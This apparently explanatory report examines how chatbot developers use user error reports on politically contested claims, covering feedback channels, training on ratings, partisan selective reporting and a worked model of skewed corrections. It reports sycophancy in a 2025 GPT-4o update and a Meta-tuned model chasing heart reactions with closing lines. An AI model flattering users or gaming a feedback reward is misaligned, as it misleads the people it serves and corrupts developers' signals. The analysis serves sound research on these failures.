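# Handling user error reports on politically contested claims

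## What a user error report is and how it reaches a model

A user error report is any message or rating a user sends to say that a chatbot's answer is wrong, with or without a proposed correction. Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Google with Gemini, let users submit these reports. Developers train and test later models on some of them, so one person's complaint can change the answers other users get. On most subjects, this helps developers correct mistakes. Reports are harder to use on contested claims, where political groups disagree about the facts or about which facts count. People who report errors on these claims are usually sincere, but they tend to notice the errors that hurt their own side. A developer that fixes only what users report could end up with a model that leans one way, even if every fix was right.

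In an invented example, a government budget office forecasts that a higher minimum wage would eliminate some jobs and lift many families out of poverty. A user who opposes the increase asks a chatbot about the forecast. The chatbot wrongly answers that the office expects no job losses and that hardly any families would leave poverty. The first mistake is a left-favouring error because it makes the political left's position look stronger, and the second is a right-favouring error. The user happens to know the jobs figure, presses thumbs-down, and types in the correct number with the page it comes from. The report is true but leaves out the poverty figure, which the user never thought to check.

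### From the complaint to the label

Reports come in through four channels, which differ mainly in how much information they give the developer. A thumbs rating records only approval or disapproval. A written report describes what is wrong. A suggested edit supplies the replacement, either through a form, as on the online encyclopedia Grokipedia, or in the user's next chat message. Public complaints, on social media or in the press, reach the developer only if someone there looks for them, and they often don't include the conversation that produced the answer.

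Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) estimated how much the extra detail helps in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers, mostly by swapping names, reversing causes or deleting a crucial step, and asked models to improve the damaged text. A small model repaired 49% of the errors without feedback, about 60% with feedback that only flagged an error, 66% with feedback that identified the problem, and 81% with feedback that explained the fix. A larger model's repair rate rose from 86% to 96%.

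The minimum-wage user has sent a thumbs-down and a suggested edit. The company logs far more than these two items. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user of its chatbot Claude gives a thumbs rating, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, users who have turned off activity saving and then send feedback also share the last 24 hours of their chats, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. The surrounding conversation helps a reviewer see whether the user pushed the chatbot towards the wrong answer.

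The next step is to filter the complaints, because a large share concern only one person's wishes. In one example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan. They used a model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% of the cases as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of the 165 classifications sampled. The jobs figure passes this filter easily. But contested claims also produce a lot of complaints that are much harder to classify, such as one that the answer "ignored the small businesses", which could be a matter of taste or could point to an omission that misleads every reader.

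A person or program then labels the report. Google's reviewers, for example, judge whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. That work combines triage and adjudication, which are worth keeping separate. Triage sorts reports by kind, urgency and where they should go, and adjudication then decides whether the answer was wrong and what should replace it.

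Ratings can be used to train a model without anyone judging whether the user is right. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Meta. The team labelled each response from the Meta AI chatbot 1 if a user had given it a heart emoji (a "Love" reaction) and 0 if not, without checking whether the response was true, and trained on a million of these examples.

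### How a report changes what a model asserts

From the label, a report can go to a training set, a test set, a system prompt or a search index.

The training set is the most consequential of these and the hardest to follow. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest version, the examples are answers for the model to imitate, so a developer could write a correct reply to the minimum-wage question and add it to the set, making the model somewhat more likely to produce similar replies. Preference tuning is fine-tuning that makes responses people rated well more likely and responses they rated badly less likely. People can't rate every response, so developers usually train a second model, a reward model, to predict the ratings. The main model writes responses, the reward model scores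 them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Any score used this way is a reward signal, and developers generally combine several.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on real users' heart reactions to a chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so they raised the share of hearted messages in the training data to 10%. The reward model predicted the popularity of new chatbot versions well, and across ten versions its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts from live users. Tuning a model on this signal raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% at a low weight and by 28% at a higher one. The tuned model also became more bubbly, and when the signal was weighted too heavily, it began closing conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect more hearts. Han and colleagues warn that the score mainly captures positive tone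 and that developers should use it only alongside separate checks, including checks for factuality. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning in the second week, which is a sensible commercial reason but unrelated to accuracy.

User reports of factual errors also reach training. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, note that OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as non-factual, along with other labelled comparisons, and that this reduced GPT-4's tendency to make things up.

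In a test set, a report changes the model only indirectly, by changing what the developer measures. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, which describes their safety and performance tests, OpenAI reports running them on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured how often the new models made any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. The distinction between these measures matters for contested claims. In the minimum-wage case, a model could pass the second test by getting the jobs figure right and still get poverty wrong. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) gives a similar figure for an earlier release, 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 set favours error-prone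 cases and does not represent ordinary traffic. The set also contains only errors that a user noticed and chose to flag.

Changes at the last two destinations, the system prompt and the search index, don't alter the model itself. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation and can rewrite within hours. The search index supplies pages when the chatbot looks things up before answering. If the wrong jobs figure came from a web page, the remedy is to stop using that page. Meta has a separate form for reporting a source or link that its chatbot relied on.

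A single wrong answer does not show that a model holds a false belief, because chatbots produce answers partly by chance and can answer the same question differently a minute later. "Model belief" means a stable tendency to assert something across different wordings of a question. To find out whether the jobs error is a belief, a developer might word the question twenty ways and ask each version several times. If nearly all the answers deny any job losses, the model has the false belief. If only two or three do, the user saw a chance error, and retraining on that one report may achieve little. The same test applies after a fix, because a model that gives the right figure only for the reporter's exact wording has not changed its belief.

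### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback making a model behave worse is a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update bundled several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

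This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the primary signal scores an accurate but unwelcome answer 0.2 points above an agreeable one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable one 0.5 points higher. If thumbs get a share $w$ of the total weight, the accurate answer leads by $0.2(1-w) - 0.5w$, or $0.2 - 0.7w$. At a weight of 10%, it leads by 0.13 points. Above about 29%, the agreeable answer wins, and training favours it whenever the choice comes up. OpenAI did not publish its real weights or how much of the damage each change caused.

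The checks before launch missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed that against the good results and launched. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

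The A/B test relied in part on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training, so it was poorly suited to reveal that users were rewarding the wrong thing. OpenAI's account does not concern political facts, so it isn't evidence that ratings moved a model left or right. But the same problem applies to ratings of politically contested claims, because a thumbs-down can mean "this is false" or "I wish this were false", and the button records both the same way.

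### Who sends feedback, and what it adds

Information on who presses these buttons is old and patchy. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, when the product was six months old. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs buttons, 62.9% had rated a regenerated answer against the first, and 29.0% had written a comment. These shares are surely too high for users in general, since Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out people who had given feedback. They are also shares of people, while Meta's 0.1% is a share of messages, so the figures don't conflict. Respondents were mostly men (63.1%), more than three quarters were under 35, and 41.0% had more than casual experience with AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT.

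The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product, report a bug or suggest a feature. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Only 11.2% of these commenters reported hearing back from OpenAI. Most respondents (80.4%) had not given feedback about ChatGPT anywhere else, and those who had mainly used Twitter. Complaints about politics were therefore probably a small share of the feedback in 2023, but the survey did not ask about them specifically, and chatbots have since gained far more users, who are more typical of the general public.

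Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback can improve a model's answers, and that some earlier research found it too noisy to help because the judges were at fault. They took 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations and had models revise the original answers with and without it. Feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. They then took only the cases where the revision made with feedback solved the problem and the other did not, and asked a strong model which was better. It picked the revision that solved the problem just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Models seem to have trouble recognising a correction that they could not have made themselves, and the judge favoured improvements in style.

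If that holds for political claims, a developer that lets a model screen incoming reports would tend to discard the ones that contain real news. It may not, though. The cleanest tests used software, mathematics and logic problems, where the planted error was definitely an error. In the real conversations, "resolved" meant that the revision did what the user had asked, not that the user was right. If a user confidently "corrected" a true statement about immigration and the model gave way, that would count as a success. Even on whether the revision did what the user had asked, the automatic scoring agreed only weakly with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

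### What the companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all tell users that feedback may help to improve their products, and most mention training explicitly. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the whole conversation attached to a rating may be used for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. xAI (2025), which makes the chatbot Grok and now calls itself SpaceXSI, has the same rule. Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default but may do so if they send feedback. Under these rules, only the conversations that an opted-out user chooses to rate can still be used for training, so the developer can train on that person's complaints and praise but not on the uneventful exchanges in between.

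Meta is vaguer. It lists people's interactions with its AI features among its data sources and human ratings among its possible labels, and it says on a page about business chats that feedback may be used to improve its AI. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, judged in its *xAI Transparency Report* that xAI's privacy wording on feedback did not directly answer the centre's question about the role of usage data in training.

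In these documents, none of the five companies publishes a procedure for reports on politically contested claims. They don't say who would rule on the minimum-wage report, what evidence would settle it, or whether they count which political side the accepted corrections help. The closest thing to a formal right of correction is Google's process for people who ask it, under privacy laws such as the European Union's, to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. A senator could use that process to report a false statement about their own record, but it doesn't cover disputed claims about wages or crime. The companies may well have internal rules, but outsiders can't inspect them.

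### Selective reporters and coordinated campaigns

Selective reporters and coordinated campaigns can each skew the reports a developer receives. A selective reporter believes each report they file but mostly notices or reports errors that hurt their own side. The minimum-wage user is an example, at least on this occasion. A coordinated campaign is a group of people or accounts that file reports by arrangement to change a model's answers. Its reports may be false, but an advocacy group could also ask its members to submit only true corrections that all favor the same side.

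Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial". They left adversarial examples in their training data and relied on a separate safety score to contain the effects. Such a score guards against dangerous answers, so it would not detect a push to change how a chatbot describes a tax bill.

Developers can detect reporting campaigns with methods used against spam, such as looking for bursts of reports, repeated wording, or new accounts that act together. Some of these checks have to happen early, because Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. This protects privacy, but a later reviewer may be unable to tell fifty people from one person with fifty accounts. Developers can also count a claim once however many people report it. This removes much of a campaign's influence through written reports,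 but not through thumbs ratings, where the number of ratings is the signal.

These defences don't work against selective reporters, who act alone and in good faith and are often correct. In the minimum-wage case, a single honest report got the jobs figure corrected, but the poverty figure stayed wrong because nobody reported it.

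## Who reports errors, and about which claims

No developer appears to have published its error reports broken down by political direction, so outsiders don't know how often chatbot users report errors as selectively as the user in the minimum-wage example. The evidence that sincere people report selectively is almost all American, and comes mostly from psychology experiments, surveys and Community Notes, a system in which volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) write corrections for misleading posts.

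### Noticing what hurts

In September 1982, militiamen in Beirut killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Palestinian and Lebanese civilians, and people around the world argued about whether Israeli forces had let them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed the same samples of American television coverage to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers. Each group rated the programmes, and the people responsible for them, as biased against its own side, a pattern psychologists now call the hostile media effect. The participants were 144 Stanford undergraduates, and according to *Media Bias Seems Greater When You Care About The Issue*, the researchers recruited some of them from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations.

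Vallone and colleagues had two explanations. Partisans disagreed about what fair coverage would look like, so a programme that gave both sides equal weight could seem unfair to anyone who thought one side was plainly right. Partisans also seem to have taken in different content. Pro-Israeli viewers counted 16 references in the clips that made Israel look good and 57 that made it look bad, according to the Washington Post. The psychologist Richard Perloff, who got the same clashing reactions from pro-Israeli and pro-Arab participants, says in Newswatch's *Two views of the same news find opposite biases* (2006) that people who are deeply invested in one side are quicker to spot and remember what hurts it than what helps it.

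That comes close to describing a selective reporter, but the experiment measured impressions of bias in coverage of one bitter conflict. The researchers planted no errors in the clips to check complaints against, and Newswatch points out that the experiment did not address whether the coverage was biased. Still, Lee Ross told the Washington Post that knowing more about the conflict did not protect viewers from the effect, and that the best-informed partisans were the most prone to it. So an error report with an exact figure and a page reference could easily come from someone who is more selective than average.

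### What payment for accuracy changes

Some people give partisan answers they don't believe. In 2015, two teams of American political scientists, one led by John Bullock and the other by Markus Prior, published survey experiments that asked factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually give different answers, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. They offered a random share of respondents small payments for correct answers. In both sets of experiments, the payments sharply narrowed the gap between the parties. Apparently many people knew the answer that was less favorable to their party, or could work it out, but gave the more favorable one when they weren't paid to be right. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, cite a similar result from 2023, in which paying people to judge news headlines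 correctly raised accuracy and reduced partisan bias.

Chatbot users aren't paid for accurate feedback, so some of their reports on contested claims probably express political loyalty more than a considered view that the answer is wrong. Such reports seem most likely to come through the thumbs button, which takes a second to press. Asking users for a source might discourage these reports, although these experiments did not test that.

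Payment also doesn't address which errors people look for. Survey respondents have to answer every question, so the experiments show what people say about a fact when asked about it. Chatbot users, however, choose which answers to question. A user could be accurate about every error they report and still look only for errors of one kind.

### Accurate and one-sided at once

Martel and colleagues tested this combination. In late 2022 they showed 2,380 Americans a scrolling page of 80 headlines, 20 about entertainment and 60 about politics. Half of the political headlines were true and half were false, with equal numbers favouring each party. The researchers asked participants to flag anything false or misleading and explain each flag in a sentence or two.

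Whether a headline was true affected flagging much more than which party it favoured. Participants were most likely to flag false headlines that favoured the other side. The odds of a flag were about 21% lower for false headlines that favoured their own side, and about 79% lower for true headlines that favoured the other side. The partisan effect is fairly small, but one party having more false headlines can't explain it, because the researchers used the same number for each side.

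More political participants flagged more headlines, and did so more accurately. Martel and colleagues scored everyone on political knowledge, strength of opinion and dislike of the other party, then split the sample in half. The more political half submitted 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, compared with 5,305 flags and 61.5% for the less political half. The more political half was also more one-sided in which headlines it flagged. Of all participants, 30.7% flagged nothing, even though they were taking a paid survey with explicit instructions to look for falsehoods.

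The partisan effect is much larger in the field, where people choose what to look at. Martel and colleagues also analysed the first five months of Community Notes, from January to June 2021, when it was a pilot with 4,025 selected users. They estimated each user's politics from the accounts that user followed. Two professional fact-checkers judged whether each of 461 of the flagged posts was misleading, and a separate group of people judged which party each post favoured. The flags on those posts divided as follows.

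| Fact-checkers' verdict on the flagged post | Post favoured the other side | Post favoured the flagger's own side |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 67.1% | 11.8% |
| Not misleading | 16.2% | 4.8% |

About 79% of the flags were correct, and 85% of those correct flags were against posts that favoured the other political side. Flags against the other side were, if anything, correct slightly more often (81%) than flags against the flagger's own side (71%). Users with more extreme politics flagged more posts and picked more of them from the other side, but Martel and colleagues found no evidence that their accuracy differed.

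Selective flagging by both sides is a much more natural explanation for this pattern than one party posting more falsehoods. Suppose that all the misleading posts favoured Republicans and that users flagged misleading posts without regard to party. Every correct flag from a Democrat would then count as a flag against the other side, and every correct flag from a Republican as a flag against their own, so Democrats would have to write 85% of the correct flags to produce the 85% figure. That is possible, since only 1,046 of the pilot users wrote any notes and Martel and colleagues don't give a party breakdown of those who did. But the pilot users as a whole averaged almost exactly in the middle, at -0.03 on a scale from -2.5 (most Democratic) to 2.5 (most Republican).

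The 461 posts over-represent those that attracted several notes, and the data don't show which posts each user saw and left alone. Still, *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, an earlier study of the pilot by Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), found a similar pattern. Contributors tended to write notes on posts from the other party and to rate notes by its members as unhelpful, according to the summary in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). MIT Sloan adds that for 86% of the 57 flagged posts checked in the study, at least one professional fact-checker agreed with the flaggers.

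A developer who checks whether reports are true won't screen out selective reporters, because their reports are true. Excluding strong partisans by some other means would be unwise, because in the survey they supplied about two-thirds of the flags, and their flags were more accurate than the rest.

### Whether one side errs more

Community Notes contributors flag Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'. If both sides flagged selectively but were equally numerous, equally active and equally often wrong, their flags would roughly balance. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes that contributors proposed in English between January 2023 and June 2024, and found that 60% were on posts by Republicans. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Among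 the 19,569 notes that met this cross-partisan agreement rule, the Republican share rose to 70%, or 2.3 notes on Republicans' posts for every one on Democrats'.

Renault and colleagues considered two reasons the gap might be misleading. The first was that Republicans might post more, but Democrats had posted more in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts. The second was that more of the contributors might be Democrats. Renault and colleagues argue that the agreement rule should then have shrunk the gap, since Republican raters would have rejected the unfair notes, but the gap grew under the rule.

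Their argument is strong but doesn't quite settle the matter. The agreement rule can reject unfair notes on Republicans' posts, but if Republican contributors were scarce, false posts by Democrats would go uncorrected because nobody had written notes on them. Contributors may lean left. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, stress that contributors select themselves, and found that notes cited left-leaning sources about 52% of the time and right-leaning ones about 14%. But these figures cover only the half of the links that a media-rating website had scored, and citing a mainstream newspaper that the website places on the left is weak evidence of a contributor's own politics.

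The 2.3 ratio combines two smaller ones. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and raters upheld those notes about 1.5 times as often (10.4% against 6.8%). Who volunteers and what they look for could explain the first ratio, but less easily the second. If Democrats were searching Republicans' posts especially thoroughly, they would presumably reach the doubtful cases sooner, and the acceptance rate for notes on Republicans' posts would be lower, not higher. When contributors concentrated on one prominent politician, Joe Biden, raters upheld only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on his posts.

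So Republicans on X probably did post more misleading content in this period, and selective flagging also happened. Research on politicians fits this. *Fact checks focus on famous politicians not partisans* finds that professional fact-checkers did not check Republican members of Congress more often than Democratic ones between 2018 and 2021, after accounting for prominence and other factors. According to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, 11.3% of the links that Republican politicians shared in 2020 to 2022 went to untrustworthy sites, up from 5.9% in 2016 to 2018, while the Democratic figure stayed below 1%. But in recent work, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs call it an open question whether partisan differences in fact-checking reflect biased selection or real differences in who spreads misinformation.

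A developer can't tell from these figures what ratio to expect in its own reports. The figures cover falsehoods that people chose to post, and a chatbot's errors have other causes, such as gaps in its training data or a bad search result. Republicans on X shared more misleading posts in 2023, but that doesn't show whether a given model makes more right-favouring or left-favouring errors. The pattern may not hold for people elsewhere either, since the study of politicians' links also notes a difference between the United States and the other countries it covered. In a country with six parties, it's also unclear what "the other side" would mean.

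### Millions of requests for notes

The contributors who write notes are a small, committed group. Since July 2024, X has also let any user with a verified phone number ask for a note on a post. When the main study of this feature was done, five requests on a post could trigger an alert to "top writers", contributors whose past notes had done well. This is probably the closest public equivalent to a chatbot's report button, because ordinary users complain and somebody else decides whether to act.

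Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Request a Note*, collected all 5,888,351 requests made up to 20 May 2025. These came from 1,689,152 users and concerned about 2.4 million posts. Only 154,090 posts (6.3%) received the five requests needed to trigger an alert, but these posts drew more than half of all requests. The researchers then studied 98,685 English-language posts that had reached this threshold.

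Of these posts, 53.6% received a note, but Chuai and colleagues estimate that requests prompted notes on only about 12% of the posts. The first note typically arrived about 8 hours after the post, while the fifth request came after more than 13 hours.

Politics was the most common topic, covering 37% of the requested posts, but political posts were less likely than others to receive a note. They made up 42.4% of the posts that never received one and 32.4% of those that did. Chuai and colleagues suggest that contributors may have stricter standards than the people requesting notes, or may prefer claims that are easy to check and avoid ambiguous political ones. The team also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score how misleading each post was, from 0 to 1. Posts with notes averaged 0.405 and posts without them averaged 0.389, so the difference between the two groups isn't mainly in how misleading the posts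 were.

The partisan differences are small and easy to overstate. Chuai and colleagues scored each post's author from -1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican), based on which politicians and other public figures the author followed. The average was -0.035 across all the requested posts, 0.023 for those with notes and -0.095 for those without. Other things being equal, a post from the most Republican account had about 11% higher odds of getting a note than one from the most Democratic account.

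The numbers are too weak to support Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs's description of requesters as disproportionately targeting Democratic posts. The average of -0.035 is very close to the middle of the scale, and individual posts varied widely (the standard deviation was 0.77). Democrats also seem to post somewhat more on X, so one would expect roughly this slight Democratic lean if users requested notes without regard to party. The figures do suggest that contributors chose slightly more Republican posts than they left alone.

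The scores are also poorly suited to measuring selective reporting because they give the politics of the authors, while the people making the requests are anonymous. The researchers could score only 45.8% of the authors. An average near zero could mean that requesters ignored party, or that Republicans and Democrats targeted each other in about equal numbers. A developer that knew the political direction of its reports but nothing about who sent them would face the same ambiguity.

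### Asking Grok instead

Many X users now ask a chatbot whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search tool, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found a share of 21.7% in a sample of 41,735 Grok interactions from August to November. The studies covered different periods and used different sampling methods, which may explain some of the gap.

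People who asked Grok to check something were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. The reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity on the same social network. A developer that treats its own users' reports as representative of public opinion could therefore be misled.

Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. This suggests that users weren't simply targeting the other party, and it lends some support to the view that Republicans' posts gave people more to doubt. Grok and Perplexity also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, but this is weaker evidence because the bots' ratings aren't very reliable. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

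Asking for a fact-check is also different from reporting an error. A Republican who asks Grok about another Republican's post may doubt it, or may want a "yes" to show to a sceptical friend. Mei and colleagues found that fact-checking requests were more common deep in conversation threads, and that some users asked Grok to settle an argument or take their side. Researchers can't easily tell whether a user who writes "is this true?" is curious or suspicious.

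These questions may be replacing some of the older kind of report. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared Community Notes activity in the three months after Grok's launch on X with a projection from the three months before it. Requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection.

### Who thinks chatbots are slanted

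The largest study of political reactions to chatbots measures perceived slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 judgements. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left lean at all eight companies and Democrats at seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, followed by xAI's. The perceived lean of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's, which on average were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The companies have since replaced these models, so the ranking may well be out of date.

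The hostile media effect alone can't explain these results. If people only saw bias against themselves, Democrats would have complained that the models leaned right. Many of them saw a left lean instead, which suggests that the answers did sound more like the American left than the American right. Republicans perceived a stronger left slant than Democrats did, as the hostile media effect would predict, but the study can't show that the effect was the cause.

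An answer can lean left in tone without containing errors that favour the left. One answer that users saw as left-leaning, from an Alibaba model, was that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence. A conservative user might reasonably object, but the answer contains no wrong figure to correct. Hall says that users may see a factually incorrect answer as neutral and fail to see a correct one as neutral. He suspects that announcing that it will stick to the facts could even make a model seem biased.

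The study gives some reason to expect that reports about these models would have come disproportionately from the right. Republicans saw more to object to, and Democrats who noticed a left lean had less reason to mind it. But the researchers asked people to judge answers they were shown. They did not measure whether anyone would have filed a report unprompted, or whether the answers that bothered people most were the ones with factual errors.

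## How unequal reporting skews a model even when every accepted correction is true

Suppose conservative Americans do report more chatbot errors than liberals, which seems plausible if the answers sound left-leaning to them. An invented example shows how much this could matter even if the developer accepted only true corrections. A chatbot has 1,000 left-favouring errors and 1,000 right-favouring errors. In each cycle (the time between one round of corrections and the next), users report 30% of the remaining left-favouring errors and 10% of the remaining right-favouring ones. Reviewers judge every report correctly, the developer fixes every reported error, and nothing else changes.

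In the first cycle, users report 300 left-favouring errors and 100 right-favouring ones, so 700 and 900 remain. In the second, they report 210 and 90, leaving 490 and 810. After the third, 343 and 729 remain. Nearly half the model's errors are gone, and its answers are better for everyone. But it is also more lopsided, with about two right-favouring errors for every left-favouring one, even though users reported honestly and reviewers made no mistakes.

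The formula for each kind of error is

$$E(n) = E(0)(1-r)^n$$

where $E(0)$ is the number of errors at the start, $r$ is the reporting rate and $n$ is the number of cycles. For left-favouring errors, $1{,}000 \times 0.7^3 = 343$.

### When the gap closes and when it lasts

If no new errors arise, the gap between the two numbers peaks at 422 after five cycles. It then shrinks because few left-favouring errors are left to fix, while user reports are still slowly reducing the right-favouring ones. The ratio keeps growing by a factor of 0.9/0.7 (about 1.29) per cycle, but a high ratio matters less when few errors remain, so a patient developer could wait for the gap to close.

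In practice, new errors keep appearing because the world changes and each new model version introduces mistakes. Suppose 100 new errors of each kind appear per cycle. The number of each kind levels off when users report errors as fast as new ones appear, which happens at 100 divided by the reporting rate. That gives about 333 left-favouring errors (100/0.3) and 1,000 right-favouring errors (100/0.1).

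| Cycles completed | Left / right, no new errors | Gap | Left / right, 100 new of each per cycle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 700 / 900 | 200 | 800 / 1,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 343 / 729 | 386 | 562 / 1,000 | 438 |
| 5 | 168 / 590 | 422 | 445 / 1,000 | 555 |
| 15 | 5 / 206 | 201 | 336 / 1,000 | 664 |

With new errors arriving, the right-favouring total never falls, and the gap becomes permanent. It also becomes hard to see, because once the numbers settle, users report 100 errors of each kind per cycle (30% of 333 left-favouring errors and 10% of 1,000 right-favouring ones). A developer that counted its accepted corrections by direction would find them balanced, even though the model had three times as many right-favouring errors as left-favouring ones.

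### Why equal acceptance rates don't show neutrality

Real users also send in mistaken reports. Suppose that in the first cycle, users file 600 mistaken complaints of left-favouring errors along with the 300 true ones, and 200 mistaken complaints of right-favouring errors along with the 100 true ones. Reviewers accept 90% of true reports and 5% of mistaken ones, whichever side the report helps.

Reviewers accept 300 of the 900 complaints about left-favouring errors (270 true and 30 mistaken). They accept 100 of the 300 complaints about right-favouring errors (90 true and 10 mistaken). The acceptance rate is 33% for both groups.

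Each mistaken correction replaces a correct answer with a wrong one that helps the other side. The left-favouring total is therefore 1,000 − 270 + 10 = 740, and the right-favouring total is 1,000 − 90 + 30 = 940. The developer could truthfully say that it upholds complaints from both directions at the same rate, but its model would still have 200 more right-favouring errors than left-favouring ones. The acceptance rate depends on how many of the reports are true and how reviewers treat them, so it doesn't reflect errors that nobody reported.

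Equal acceptance rates don't even show that the reviewers were fair. If just over half of the complaints about right-favouring errors were true, and reviewers upheld only 60% of the true ones, the acceptance rate would still be about a third.

Unequal acceptance rates are ambiguous too. A developer that upholds fewer complaints from one side may be biased against it, or may be receiving more doubtful complaints from it. Researchers on police discrimination know this problem well. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. The officers apply one standard to everyone, yet 75% of their searches of white drivers succeed and only 50% of their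 searches of black drivers, so they appear to search black drivers on weaker evidence. Simoiu and colleagues also construct two situations with identical search rates and success rates in which the officers discriminate against opposite groups.

### What a 3:1 ratio of reports can mean

The developer in the example sees only the reports. Even if it could screen out every mistaken one, it would have 300 true reports of left-favouring errors and 100 of right-favouring ones. The model might have made 1,000 errors of each kind, with users reporting 30% of the left-favouring ones and 10% of the right-favouring ones. Or it might have made 1,500 left-favouring errors and 500 right-favouring ones, with users reporting 20% of both. The developer can't tell from the reports whether the reporting or the model is lopsided, and the two problems need different remedies.

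A second cycle would distinguish the two models if no new errors arose. The model with equal errors would receive 210 reports of left-favouring errors and 90 of right-favouring ones, while the model with unequal errors would receive 240 and 80. But suppose 300 new left-favouring and 100 new right-favouring errors arise in each cycle. Both models then get 300 and 100 reports every cycle, even though one has 1,000 errors of each kind and the other has 1,500 left-favouring and 500 right-favouring errors.

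Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different underlying facts would produce the same data. City governments face it when residents report problems such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few fallen trees or few people who report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) prove that a city cannot tell which explanation is right from the reports alone if it discards duplicate reports of the same incident. Using the duplicates, they estimated that people report incidents about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. A threefold difference in reporting rates is therefore realistic, even on a subject that isn't politically contested.

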